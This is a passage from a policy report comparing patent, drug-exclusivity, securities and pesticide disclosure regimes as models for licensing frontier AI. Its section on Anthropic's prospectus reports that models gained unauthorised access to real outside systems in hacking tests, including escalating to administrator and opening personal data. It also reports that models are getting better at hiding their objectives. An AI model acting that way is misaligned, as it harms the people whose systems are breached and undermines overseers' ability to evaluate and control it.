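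These results favor disclosure, and the laureates' fear looks mistaken. But a citation does not prove that anyone learned from the cited patent, since lawyers and patent examiners add many citations. An older survey that Ouellette reviews suggests that inventors learn from roughly half of the patents they cite. The study's design may also understate the benefit, because the same inventions were already being published in Europe at about the same time.

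### Is disclosure a good reason to grant patents?

Sceptics doubt that disclosure contributes much. In a 2005 article that Hegde and colleagues quote, Benjamin Roin wrote that patent disclosures play "an insignificant role" in spreading research between firms. In *The Misunderstood Function of Disclosure in Patent Law* (2010), Devlin argues that many patents are too vague to be useful, with those in information technology perhaps the worst. Lawyers write them to secure broad rights while revealing as little as possible. Chien cites a patent that describes a slice of bread as "a first bread layer having a first perimeter surface". Devlin adds that many inventors avoid reading patents because a company that knowingly infringes one may have to pay triple damages.

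Only 4% of the patent readers in Ouellette's survey worried about legal consequences. But most of these readers worked in universities and had no product to be sued over, so the finding is weaker evidence about companies.

Devlin's better argument is that the public would often learn how a patented invention works without the patent document, because competitors can take the product apart once it is on sale. He accepts that reverse engineering is slow and costly, and that whoever does it may keep the findings private. A clear patent would save that expense. He nevertheless concludes that the main purpose of patents is to reward people for inventing and selling things, and that disclosure should give way when it conflicts with that purpose.

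The library and publication studies, which both appeared after Roin wrote, make his claim hard to sustain because they found that better or earlier access to patents changed what other inventors did. They leave Devlin's position mostly intact. Both studies took inventions that somebody had already decided to patent and varied how easily or how soon others could read about them. Neither measured how many secrets inventors disclosed because they were offered a patent, which is the number needed to justify granting patents for the sake of disclosure. The library effect was also strongest in chemistry, where a structure or recipe can be written down exactly, and Furman and colleagues say that its weakness in other fields gives the critics qualified support.

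Ouellette, who defends disclosure, agrees with the critics that disclosure alone could not justify patents. In her view, "we require disclosure because we grant patents". Society already accepts exclusive rights to encourage invention, so it should get a good explanation of the invention in return. This is a sensible rule for a system that exists for another reason, but a weaker argument for creating a new exclusive right mainly to extract information, which is what a patent-style frontier licence would do.

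### Would the patent bargain work for frontier AI?

A frontier AI developer can sell a model's answers without revealing how it trained the model. Patent disclosure would be most valuable for secrets of this kind, but the comparison of patents with secrecy implies that the developer won't apply for a patent, because it can profit from the method without disclosing it. Much of its know-how would be hard to claim in a patent anyway. Even if a training method qualified, the owner would struggle to discover that a rival had used it inside a private data centre, and a patent it couldn't enforce would be worth little, however long it lasted.

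The patent term is also too long for frontier AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a patent application filed that day could give its owner exclusive rights until November 2042. By the time the public could use the invention freely, it would be mainly of historical interest. *Expired patents*, a paper on how universities can use old patents, makes the same point about fast-changing fields in general.

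The patent office's timetable cancels most of the advantage a developer would get from a 20-year term, even though that term would cover an AI method's entire commercial life. If the profit from a method halved every year, then at the same 5% discount rate the developer would earn about 67% of the method's total value in the first 18 months, while its application was still secret. It would have earned about 90% by month 38, when the office had granted half of the applications filed in 2005. A patent granted then would let the developer exclude rivals for only the last tenth of the value. Between publication and grant, competitors could read and use the method, and the developer could at best collect royalties later.

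Publication also reaches countries where the developer has no patent, and anyone there may read the American document and use the method freely. Around 2000, language barriers and the difficulty of searching slowed this down. Hegde and colleagues found larger effects from American publication when the matching foreign application was in Japanese, which suggests that many inventors had not been reading the Japanese version. Machine translation and AI search have presumably removed much of that delay. Foreign copying of an ordinary invention costs the owner some sales, but publishing a patent on a method that makes a dangerous model easier to build would give the instructions to foreign governments and criminals whom no patent court is likely to restrain.

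A patent would also give overseers little of the information they want. Enablement does not require the applicant to report how the invention fails, what went wrong in testing or how well the company guards it. Drug patents have the same gap. Morten complains that drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration extensive data on safety and effectiveness, most of it in secret, and that the public gets essentially none of it in return for longer patents.

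## Does drug exclusivity make trial data public?

In the United States, drug exclusivity mostly does not make trial data public. Drug companies earn exclusivity by running expensive trials and submitting the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps most of what it receives confidential. The European Union publishes much more of the same material without ending the companies' protection, so the exchange can work without secrecy. Since 2016, legal scholars have proposed exclusivity for medical algorithms, and these proposals are the nearest precedent for offering AI developers market protection in return for disclosure.

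### How data exclusivity works

Before a company (the sponsor) can sell a new drug, it must show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. The sponsor tests the drug on people, for about six years on average, and then submits the evidence. This includes a clinical study report for each trial, which details how the sponsor ran the trial and whether the drug met the trial's goals, with the trial plan and statistical methods attached. A clinical summary brings the trials together, and a clinical overview gives the sponsor's own assessment of benefits and risks.

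A generic company can rely on the original drug's trials instead of repeating them if it shows that its product is equivalent, but data exclusivity makes it wait. If the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient in January 2027, a generic company can't file an application that relies on the drug's trials until January 2032, or January 2031 if it also challenges a patent on the drug. If the patent owner promptly sues over that early challenge, the FDA generally can't approve the generic until July 2034 unless the generic company wins in court first.

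INET's *Rethinking Pharmaceutical Innovation Policy* distinguishes a drug company's knowledge of a compound from what it learns in trials about whether the compound is safe and works in people. A patent can protect the compound, while data exclusivity protects the investment in the trials. A patent also blocks a rival that discovers the same compound independently, whereas data exclusivity usually leaves that rival free to run its own trials and seek approval, though few companies would pay to repeat them.

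The two rights also differ in who enforces them. A patent owner has to sue, and *Big Data, Patents, and the Future of Medicine* (Price 2016) cites a survey in which the median cost of the largest patent suits was $5 million. The FDA enforces data exclusivity itself by refusing to approve the copy, so no lawsuit is needed. Many drugs have both protections at once.

| What earns the protection | Term | What a rival cannot do |
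|---|---|---|
| US: a new chemical ingredient | 5 years | File an application that relies on the original trials (4 years if it challenges a patent) |
| US: new clinical studies of an ingredient already approved | 3 years | Win approval for a copy of the change that the studies supported |
| US: a drug for a rare disease (an "orphan drug") | 7 years | Win approval of the same drug for the same disease, generally even with its own trials |
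| US: a biologic, a drug made from living cells or organisms | 12 years | Win approval for a close copy that relies on the original (it may apply after 4 years) |
| US: studies in children that the FDA requested | 6 months added to other protection | Whatever the existing protection already prevents |
| EU: a new medicine, current rules | 8 years, then 2 more | Apply on the strength of the original data for 8 years, or sell a copy for 10 |
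| EU: a new medicine, agreed reform | 8 years, then 1 more, with a possible extra year | Apply for 8 years, or sell a copy for 9 or 10 |

The current European rules also allow an eleventh year for a new use of the drug, according to Osborne Clarke. Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed on the reform on 11 December 2025. The new terms in the table come from Simmons & Simmons' *EU Reaches Agreement on Major Pharmaceutical Reform*. In *The 2026 pharma package*, Taylor Wessing expected final adoption in autumn 2026. Member states then have 24 months to write the directive into national law, according to HSF Kramer (2026), so the older terms still apply in December 2026.

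### What the FDA sees and the public doesn't

The FDA has called its collection of clinical data the largest known in the world. Americans can read a drug's label and the FDA's summary of its own analysis, and the agency recently began publishing the letters in which it tells companies what is wrong with their applications. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov carries summary results, but Morten cites 2021 estimates that about 60% of trials missed the reporting deadline and more than 30% had not reported at all.

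Anyone can request more under the Freedom of Information Act, but a request can take years. The journalist Charles Seife asked for the data behind eteplirsen, a treatment for a rare form of muscular dystrophy that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The FDA approved it in 2016, although by Morten's account no successful trial has shown a measurable benefit. Seife took the FDA to a federal appeals court, with Morten among his lawyers, and still obtained only part of what he wanted.

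Outside researchers have found serious problems when they could read the fuller reports. Some used the reports to argue that Tamiflu, a drug stockpiled against influenza, does not meaningfully reduce hospital admissions or complications. Others showed that Canada's regulator had approved the opioid OxyContin without properly assessing the risks of misuse and addiction. Public Citizen, a consumer group, says it used public safety data to help persuade the FDA to remove 23 dangerous drugs from the market between 1971 and 2019.

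A 2025 review by Aronson and Onakpoya, which Morten cites, is better evidence than the striking cases that advocates of openness pick, because it covers many studies. It found that clinical study reports often show smaller benefits and greater harms than the medical journals do. A doctor who reads only the journals may therefore think a drug is better than the FDA's files suggest.

### Longer patents without new data

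Companies usually patent a drug long before they can sell it, so testing and official review use up part of the patent's term. In 1984 Congress let them recover some of that time through the Hatch–Waxman Act, which also created the modern shortcut for approving generics. The extension equals half the time spent on testing plus all the time the FDA spends on review, minus any delay the company caused. It can't exceed five years or carry the patent more than 14 years past the drug's approval. With six years of testing and 18 months of review, roughly the averages, the formula gives four and a half years. The limits help bring the average extension down to about 2.9 years.

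The patent office has granted more than 1,000 extensions, over 90% of them on drugs. One of them protected Gilead's HIV drug Genvoya and related drugs from 2022 to 2025 and brought the company an estimated $10 billion in extra profit, according to Morten. He isn't neutral here, since he represented an advocacy group that asked the patent office to refuse the extension. The office rejected the petition in 2020.

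Ozempic, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, illustrates Morten's complaint that extending patents gives the public almost no new data. The drug maker's application for an extension lists the tests it carried out and their dates. The file shows that testing lasted 2,970 days and that the patent office extended the patent by 1,040 days, but it contains no test results. Applicants must reveal facts that count against their claim to an extension, but the patent office has apparently never refused a drug patent extension because an applicant broke this rule.

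Some of the people who shaped the 1984 law expected it to make more trial data public. Representative Henry Waxman added section 104, which requires the FDA to release safety and effectiveness data on request once it approves a generic, or once it could legally approve one, except in "extraordinary circumstances". Public Citizen had urged Congress to make the data public as soon as the FDA approved the original drug. Senator Orrin Hatch and senior FDA officials said on the record that the exception should cover almost every drug. Waxman said little in reply until both chambers had passed the bill, when he insisted that section 104 created "a strong presumption" of access. The FDA has followed Hatch's reading ever since, mainly because it is reluctant to take on more work, Morten thinks.

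Section 104 is still law, but, as Morten concedes, it does not make disclosure a condition of an extension. He proposes adding that condition. On the day the patent office grants an extension, the FDA would publish the drug's clinical overview, clinical summary and clinical study reports, including the trial plans and statistical methods. It would remove patients' personal information and any real trade secrets, such as a new laboratory method. Congress could require this by amending the law, or the patent office could try to do it by changing its rules, with the FDA's help. A company that preferred secrecy could turn down the extension.

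Drug companies have objected to disclosing trial data since 1984, when executives from Johnson & Johnson and two other companies warned Congress that foreign competitors could use the expensive research to win approval abroad. In 2010 the industry's main lobby group, PhRMA, added the constitutional argument that publishing trade secrets from the FDA's files would take companies' property without compensation. The FDA dropped the disclosure plan it was considering.

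The objection about foreign competitors looks weaker now. European and Canadian regulators have published such documents for years, and Morten knows of no company that has used them to get a drug approved elsewhere. Users must promise not to do this, and many foreign regulators, including China's and India's, do not rely on this kind of summary data to approve generics. Drug companies might find it hard to detect a broken promise, but they have had time to find an example.

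A company could also argue that it owes nothing for an extension, because the extension only makes up for part of the patent time it lost to regulation. Crouch (2019) describes research by Erika Lietzan and Kristina Lybecker, who point out that extensions do not restore all the time lost. Morten answers that Congress created extensions as a new incentive, which companies must apply for, and that makers of pesticides and aircraft get back none of the patent time they lose to federal review. His answer is persuasive, because Congress didn't have to offer extensions and can attach conditions to them.

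The proposal's main weakness is that companies could refuse it. If a drug's trial data would ruin its sales, a longer patent is worth little, so the company would decline it and keep the data secret. As with patents, the offer would attract the companies that have the least to lose by disclosing. The offer would also come late, because the patent office takes about three years after FDA approval to grant an extension, and patients would be taking the drug in the meantime.

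Morten would prefer the FDA to open the data on every drug soon after approval, with controls on who may use them and how. He designed the narrower plan partly because FDA leaders worried about lawsuits over compensation. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg has proposed a plan closer to a full disclosure bargain, in which companies would publish their data immediately on approval in exchange for stronger data exclusivity.

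### Buying studies in children

Paediatric exclusivity is the clearest case of a government offering market protection in exchange for new information. Doctors often prescribe children drugs that companies have tested only on adults, and the market for children's use is usually too small to justify more trials. The FDA therefore sends a company a written request describing the studies it wants. If the company does the studies as requested and reports on time, it gets six more months of protection on top of the drug's existing patents and exclusivity periods.

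The company earns the six months of exclusivity even if the drug turns out not to work in children, so it doesn't need a favourable result. The law also requires the drug's label to report what the studies found, including when they failed or were inconclusive, and the FDA must publish its reviews of them. Doctors therefore get information that might otherwise not exist, whereas an ordinary patent extension rewards a company for trials it had to run anyway.

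The price can be very high because it depends on the drug's sales, not on the cost of the studies or the value of their findings. If Genvoya's estimated $10 billion was spread evenly over three years, six months of protection would be worth about $1.7 billion. For a drug with little profit left, six months might not cover the cost of a trial. A company whose protection has already ended gets nothing, even if many children take its drug.

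Lawmakers have also used extra protection to encourage the development of drugs for infections. A 2012 US law extended exclusivity for certain of these drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Pharmaceutical Innovation*. Under the EU reform, the developer of an important new antibiotic could earn a voucher for one more year of market protection on any product it chooses, except one with annual sales above €490 million in the preceding four years (Council of the EU, 2025). That cap limits what the public can pay for one antibiotic, and American paediatric exclusivity has no similar limit.

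### What Europe publishes

The European Medicines Agency already publishes the documents that Morten wants from the FDA. Companies can ask it to remove personal information and methods with "innovative features", such as a new trial design that proves effectiveness more cheaply. Readers must agree not to use the documents commercially. Two drug companies sued to stop the releases, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice sided with the agency. But the agency's website lacks data on many drugs, including eteplirsen, which European regulators rejected.

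Data exclusivity doesn't depend on secrecy, so a generic drug company in Europe that reads the trial reports must still wait for the exclusivity period to end. The risk of commercial copying is therefore mainly in countries without data exclusivity.

The EU gives an ordinary new drug ten years of protection, twice the American five. It set that term about a decade before its medicines agency began publishing clinical reports, and companies received no extra protection when publication started, so the longer term was not granted in exchange for openness. Europe's experience suggests that once a company needs a regulator's permission to sell, the regulator can publish a great deal without offering more exclusivity. Congress could make the same choice, though American law on compensation for trade secrets might make it more expensive.

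### Exclusivity for medical algorithms

The closest earlier proposals for AI came from scholars of medical software. Price's 2016 article is about what he calls black-box medicine, in which algorithms search huge collections of health data for patterns that are often too complex for anyone to explain. Supreme Court decisions between 2012 and 2014 made such algorithms harder to patent, so Price expected more developers to rely on secrecy. Secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether an algorithm works.

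Price considered giving developers of medical algorithms exclusivity like that for drugs. If the FDA had to approve the algorithms before sale, it could refuse to approve imitations for a fixed number of years. The term could vary by type of product, and enforcement would be cheap. But exclusivity would produce strong disclosure only if the law also required developers to disclose. He also thought the chance to offer exclusivity probably wouldn't justify creating an approval system that wasn't needed for other reasons.

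Price saw prizes as an attractive alternative and suggested two other exchanges. In one, the government would assemble health records and let companies use them to develop algorithms. In return, the companies would publish the algorithms, immediately or after a period of exclusive use. The government would be trading data for disclosure, and AI developers also need data.

The other exchange would pay outsiders a small share of the developer's revenue to check an algorithm. The first person to confirm that it works might receive 1%, the second 0.5%, and so on, halving each time so that the total never exceeded 2%. People who found faults would also earn rewards. Disclosure alone doesn't ensure that anyone reads and tests what a company reveals, so the payments would give outsiders a reason to do it.

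Shah (2017), in *The Oversimplification of Deregulation*, made a more specific proposal for software that helps doctors choose treatments. Congress had removed much of this software from the FDA's authority in December 2016. Shah wanted the FDA to regulate it again and give developers two or three years of exclusivity, a short term because software changes quickly. In return, developers would disclose their algorithms only to the FDA and show why they believed the algorithms were valid. Of these proposals, Shah's most resembles a frontier AI licence.

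Shah also recognized that a rival could easily get around the protection. The exclusivity she proposed would have stopped the FDA from immediately approving other software that recommended identical treatments, but a rival could rely on a different algorithm. She conceded that being first might be enough to win the market anyway, because hospitals rarely replace a system once they have bought it. Price had raised the same difficulty in 2016, arguing that regulators may be unable to tell where one product ends and another begins when a complex algorithm changes over time.

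*Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) treats disclosure as a regulatory duty. Developers would have to reveal information underlying their algorithms so that hospitals, doctors and insurers could help the FDA evaluate them. Its abstract doesn't mention exclusivity in return.

In *Accountability, Secrecy, and Innovation in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Software*, Rai, Sharma and Silcox examined what developers were disclosing. Developers regarded secrecy about their training data and model details as central to their competitive advantage. Neither the FDA nor the hospitals buying the software were asking for this information, and the FDA's public documents often contained almost none of it. Rai and colleagues recommended publishing summaries of the training data and process, which they thought would not weaken the incentive to innovate. They also recommended that the FDA set up a way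 to request full details in confidence.

These proposals apply only partly to frontier AI. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, so the original trials are good evidence about the copy. A rival frontier model has different weights and needs its own safety tests. A rule that stopped regulators from relying on the first developer's test results would therefore hinder the rival very little, so it would be of little value to the first developer.

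## What does securities registration reveal, and at what cost?

Securities registration lets a company raise money from the public but doesn't protect it from rivals. Frontier developers have good reason to want that money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. To sell shares, it had to tell investors things about its models that no AI law had required it to disclose to them.

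### How registration works

The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from offering shares to the general public until it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of the statement is a prospectus for investors. SEC staff comment on the draft, the company amends it, and sales may begin once the registration takes effect. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then requires the company to file yearly and quarterly reports and to report certain major events promptly.

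SEC staff check only whether a company has told investors enough. Some American states also used to judge whether the shares were a good buy. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying into Apple's first share offering because officials thought the shares too risky. In 1996 Congress stopped states from reviewing the merits of exchange-listed shares.

Companies must cover the topics on the SEC's list and add whatever else is needed to keep their answers from misleading people, but they need not publish everything they know. Most of these requirements apply only to material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would very probably consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh both the probability of the event and its size relative to the company.

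These duties have force because investors can sue. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a required fact, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability by proving they investigated properly. Investors who sue over the later reports generally have to show that the company knew the truth or was reckless.

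Two days before its shares began trading, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Buyers would have paid $58 billion to $64 billion, and the company could in theory have owed them that much if a falsehood had made the shares worthless. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

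A company can also be sued for describing a harm as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, kept telling investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

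Two rules limit the duty to disclose. Under confidential treatment, a company may black out terms in the contracts it files if they are not material and it normally keeps them private. SEC staff can still ask for the full text. Giving the SEC confidential information carries its own risk, since hackers broke into its filing system in 2016. Congress created the second rule, a safe harbour for forecasts, in 1995. Investors cannot win a private lawsuit over a forecast that came with meaningful warnings, or one whose author did not know it was false. Congress excluded first share offerings, so the safe harbour does not cover predictions about future models in a developer's first prospectus. Courts may still excuse a forecast there if it came with specific warnings.

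### Do investors gain from disclosure?

Economists doubted for decades that the Acts did investors any good. In 1964 George Stigler compared new share issues from the 1920s with those from after the Second World War. Relative to the market, buyers did about as well before the SEC existed as after, although results varied less in the later period. In 1973 George Benston compared companies that had published their sales before the 1934 Act with companies that had not. He expected the second group to benefit if disclosure mattered, but he found no measurable gain.

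Both men were comparing periods with very different economies, or companies that disclosed voluntarily with those that did not. A change in the law in 1964 allowed a cleaner test. Until then, the duties of the 1934 Act had applied to companies on the stock exchanges but not to large companies whose shares traded through dealers ("over the counter"). The amendments required these companies to provide audited accounts, information before shareholder meetings, and details of insiders' holdings and trades.

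Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared the newly covered companies with similar exchange-listed companies, whose duties stayed the same. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain that general market movements do not explain. The companies that had to change most had abnormal returns of about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply, and between 11.5% and 22.1% from the first proposal until the law took force. In a summary for a Cato Institute magazine, Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed the cost of compliance. A separate study, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Mandatory Disclosure and Stock Returns*, also found positive abnormal returns, along with much less volatile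 share prices.

This evidence is better than Stigler's or Benston's, and it suggests that investors valued the new rules. It does not show that society gained by the same amount, because Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of shareholders' gain came from insiders, who now found it harder to enrich themselves at the company's expense. They also concluded that disclosure made managers focus more narrowly on shareholder value. That focus benefits investors, but at a frontier developer it could make it harder to delay a profitable model for safety reasons.

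### Proprietary cost and the option of staying private

Proprietary cost is the harm a company suffers when rivals learn from its disclosures. Its accounts can reveal which products make money and how much it spends on new ones. According to a VoxEU article, rivals use this information to compete away some of the profit from a new product, so the company has less reason to develop one. But the same information can help other companies innovate, which may offset the lost innovation.

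*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, by Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, measures how mandatory reporting affects innovation in Europe, where many private companies must also publish accounts. European countries exempt companies below certain sizes from the fuller requirements, and because these thresholds differ, the requirements cover a larger share of companies in some markets than in others. Where the rules forced companies to publish, fewer of them innovated and the average company spent less on innovation. Total industry spending on innovation did not fall, because innovative activity shifted between companies. Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies* reports that bigger firms gained and that those that lost out were mostly smaller firms in niche markets.

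Having to publish accounts is unlikely to make frontier developers give up innovation, because they are so large, but it might have that effect on a smaller company trying to catch up with them. These were the effects of ordinary financial statements, and a rival would learn far more from a training method. Securities law does not normally make a company publish its source code, model weights or training recipe, because investors can value a company without being able to copy its products.

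A company's contracts can still reveal a lot about it, even through another company's filing. Smalera (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1* that Anthropic's reported deal to rent computing from xAI for $1.25 billion a month became public through the registration documents of xAI's owner, SpaceX. Anthropic's own filing was still confidential. PitchBook (2026) pointed out that the supplier is a direct competitor and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. It estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Any rival could now see this weakness through SpaceX's disclosure.

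A company that wants to avoid these costs can stay private. American law lets it raise unlimited money from institutions and wealthy individuals without registering. The continuing duties of the 1934 Act generally reach a private company only when it has over $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. Most shares that employees received as pay don't count toward these shareholder thresholds. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic raised $141 billion before it listed, more than its public offering brought in. Frontier developers can therefore grow very large before they owe the public a prospectus.

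### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, as the rules allow. It released the public version nearly five months later, on 26 October, and amended it three times before the shares began trading on 19 November. Investors therefore had 24 days to read it before trading began.

In an unusual risk section, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking abilities (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks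 or trying to evade oversight.

Anthropic also disclosed that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a model behaved badly while doing this work, it could introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic warned that its ability to measure whether they are safe "may decline".

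Readers disagreed about how candid the prospectus was. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. Both can be right, because the warnings are extraordinary next to those in other prospectuses but may still understate the danger as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees it. He has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Long lists of warnings also protect a company from lawsuits, so 94 pages of them are weak evidence of candour. The details of the hacking incidents are better evidence, because a general warning would not require them.

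The most informative changes concerned AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets a threshold for this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes one way to meet it: Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

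Zinner compared successive versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

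Zinner found no separate announcement of this in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In a technical document published the day before, Anthropic said it did not consider its new model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Someone who read only the safety documents would therefore have missed important information that the prospectus gave investors.

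Securities law probably explains why. Once Anthropic had decided that it met the threshold, it could not safely leave "may imminently meet" in a document that people were about to rely on when spending tens of billions of dollars. The change on 2 November fits the same explanation, since Anthropic stopped saying that something might happen when it already had. But Anthropic had a determination to disclose only because it had written a threshold into its own policy, and a developer with no such policy would have had none.

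The amendment also left out most of what an overseer would want to know. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to internal data, separately estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). But the public cannot see the forecasts behind Anthropic's own decision.

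In the same amendment, Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Twenty days later, when the shares were already trading, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Whether or not the threshold led to the pause, buyers in the offering learned that a warning level had been reached before they learned of a decision that could affect the company's sales.

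### Other developers' filings

SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, so it now has continuing duties as well. OpenAI had also filed by June, according to Parekh (2026), who expects it to list in 2027. Outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's account of its models with Anthropic's until OpenAI publishes its registration statement.

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have filed public reports for many years. They earn most of their money from advertising, so an accident with one model has to be much larger to matter to their investors than to investors in a company that sells little except AI. The same test failure could be material at such a company and immaterial at Alphabet, even if the two models were equally dangerous.

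### A danger to outsiders counts only if it reaches the share price

Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is worth $1 trillion and its model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $50 trillion. The expected harm to outsiders is $500 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most 1% of the company's value, or $10 billion, so investors would take into account only a fiftieth of the expected harm. Shareholders would not cover what insurance could not, and Anthropic warned, in a passage Nolan quotes, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

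Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, makes a similar complaint. In his reading, the filing lists catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue models only as risks to Anthropic. He notes that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of people's skills. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the risks to everyone else.

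Some of his examples are weak. It is hard to see why Anthropic's prospectus should have covered people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, or a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content for another AI company. His main argument doesn't depend on these examples. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects. Its duties to investors under securities law are much more exact, and investors can sue for large sums if it gets the facts wrong.

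A frontier licence could adopt that liability, along with the duty to correct a statement before permission takes effect. It would need a different test of which facts matter, based on how much harm a model could do to anyone, because a reasonable investor can ignore a danger to other people.

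## Can a government make trade secrets the price of a licence?

In the United States, a government can usually demand trade secrets as a condition of a licence if it has a safety reason and announces the terms before the company submits anything. The Supreme Court established this in a dispute over pesticides. Publishing the secrets afterwards is legally riskier, and since 2015 it has been less certain that permission to sell a product counts as something the government gives in return for them. The AI developer xAI is now testing these rules by challenging a California law on training data.

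### How pesticide makers share their data

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, a company generally can't sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers it. The company submits the formula and studies of how the product affects people, wildlife, soil and water. If the active ingredient is new, registration also protects the studies. For 10 years after registration, the EPA may not rely on them to register a rival's product unless the first company agrees. For 15 years after a company submits a study, a rival that relies on it must offer to pay that company.

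The two periods start on different dates. If a company submits its studies in January 2027 and wins registration in January 2029, it can refuse to let rivals rely on them until January 2039. From then until January 2042 it must accept payment instead, and after that rivals can rely on the studies without paying.

A rival can start selling before the price is settled. Once it makes an offer, the EPA can register its product while the two companies negotiate. If they have not agreed after 90 days, either can begin arbitration, and the arbitrator's decision is final unless there was fraud or similar misconduct. A rival that refuses to take part loses its registration, and the first company loses its right to payment if it refuses. The Act contains no formula for the price, so arbitrators have tended to start from what the studies cost and divide that between the companies.

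Drug companies have similar protection for their trials, but pesticide law gives the public access to far more. Once the EPA has registered a product, anyone may ask for the safety studies, including their methods and results. The EPA normally keeps manufacturing processes and the identity of the inactive ingredients secret, but it can disclose them to protect the public from an unreasonable risk. People who ask for the studies must affirm that they do not work for a foreign or multinational pesticide maker, because the American protection does not apply abroad and a company could otherwise use the studies to register a copy there.

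### What the Supreme Court decided in *Monsanto*

Most of these terms date from 1978, and Monsanto sued over them. It had spent more than $23.6 million on the studies it gave the EPA, and it objected to rivals relying on them and to the public reading them. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, so in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court first had to decide whether a trade secret is property.

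The Court held that a trade secret can be property. Its owner can sell it, license it or put it in trust, as with other property. Whether the government had taken that property depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each study. Congress had changed the law twice, so the answer differed by submission date.

| When Monsanto submitted the study | What the law said at the time | Would later use or disclosure be a taking? |
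|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would keep marked trade secrets confidential and not use them for rivals without permission | Yes, if the EPA broke the promise and Monsanto did not receive full compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could use and disclose the studies on the present terms | No |

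In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and could accept or decline them. The Court wrote that giving up data in exchange for the economic advantages of registration "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A company that valued its secrets more than the American market could choose to sell the pesticide only abroad.

Even for the middle period, the Court did not stop the EPA from using the studies. Monsanto had to go to arbitration first, and could then sue the United States for any shortfall in compensation. So if a federal licensing law took developers' trade secrets, the government would likely have to pay them, and a court would probably let the licensing continue.

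### Later limits on the bargain

Taken to its extreme, this reasoning would let a government abolish any trade secret by announcing in advance that nobody may sell the product without publishing the secret. Later courts have resisted that conclusion.

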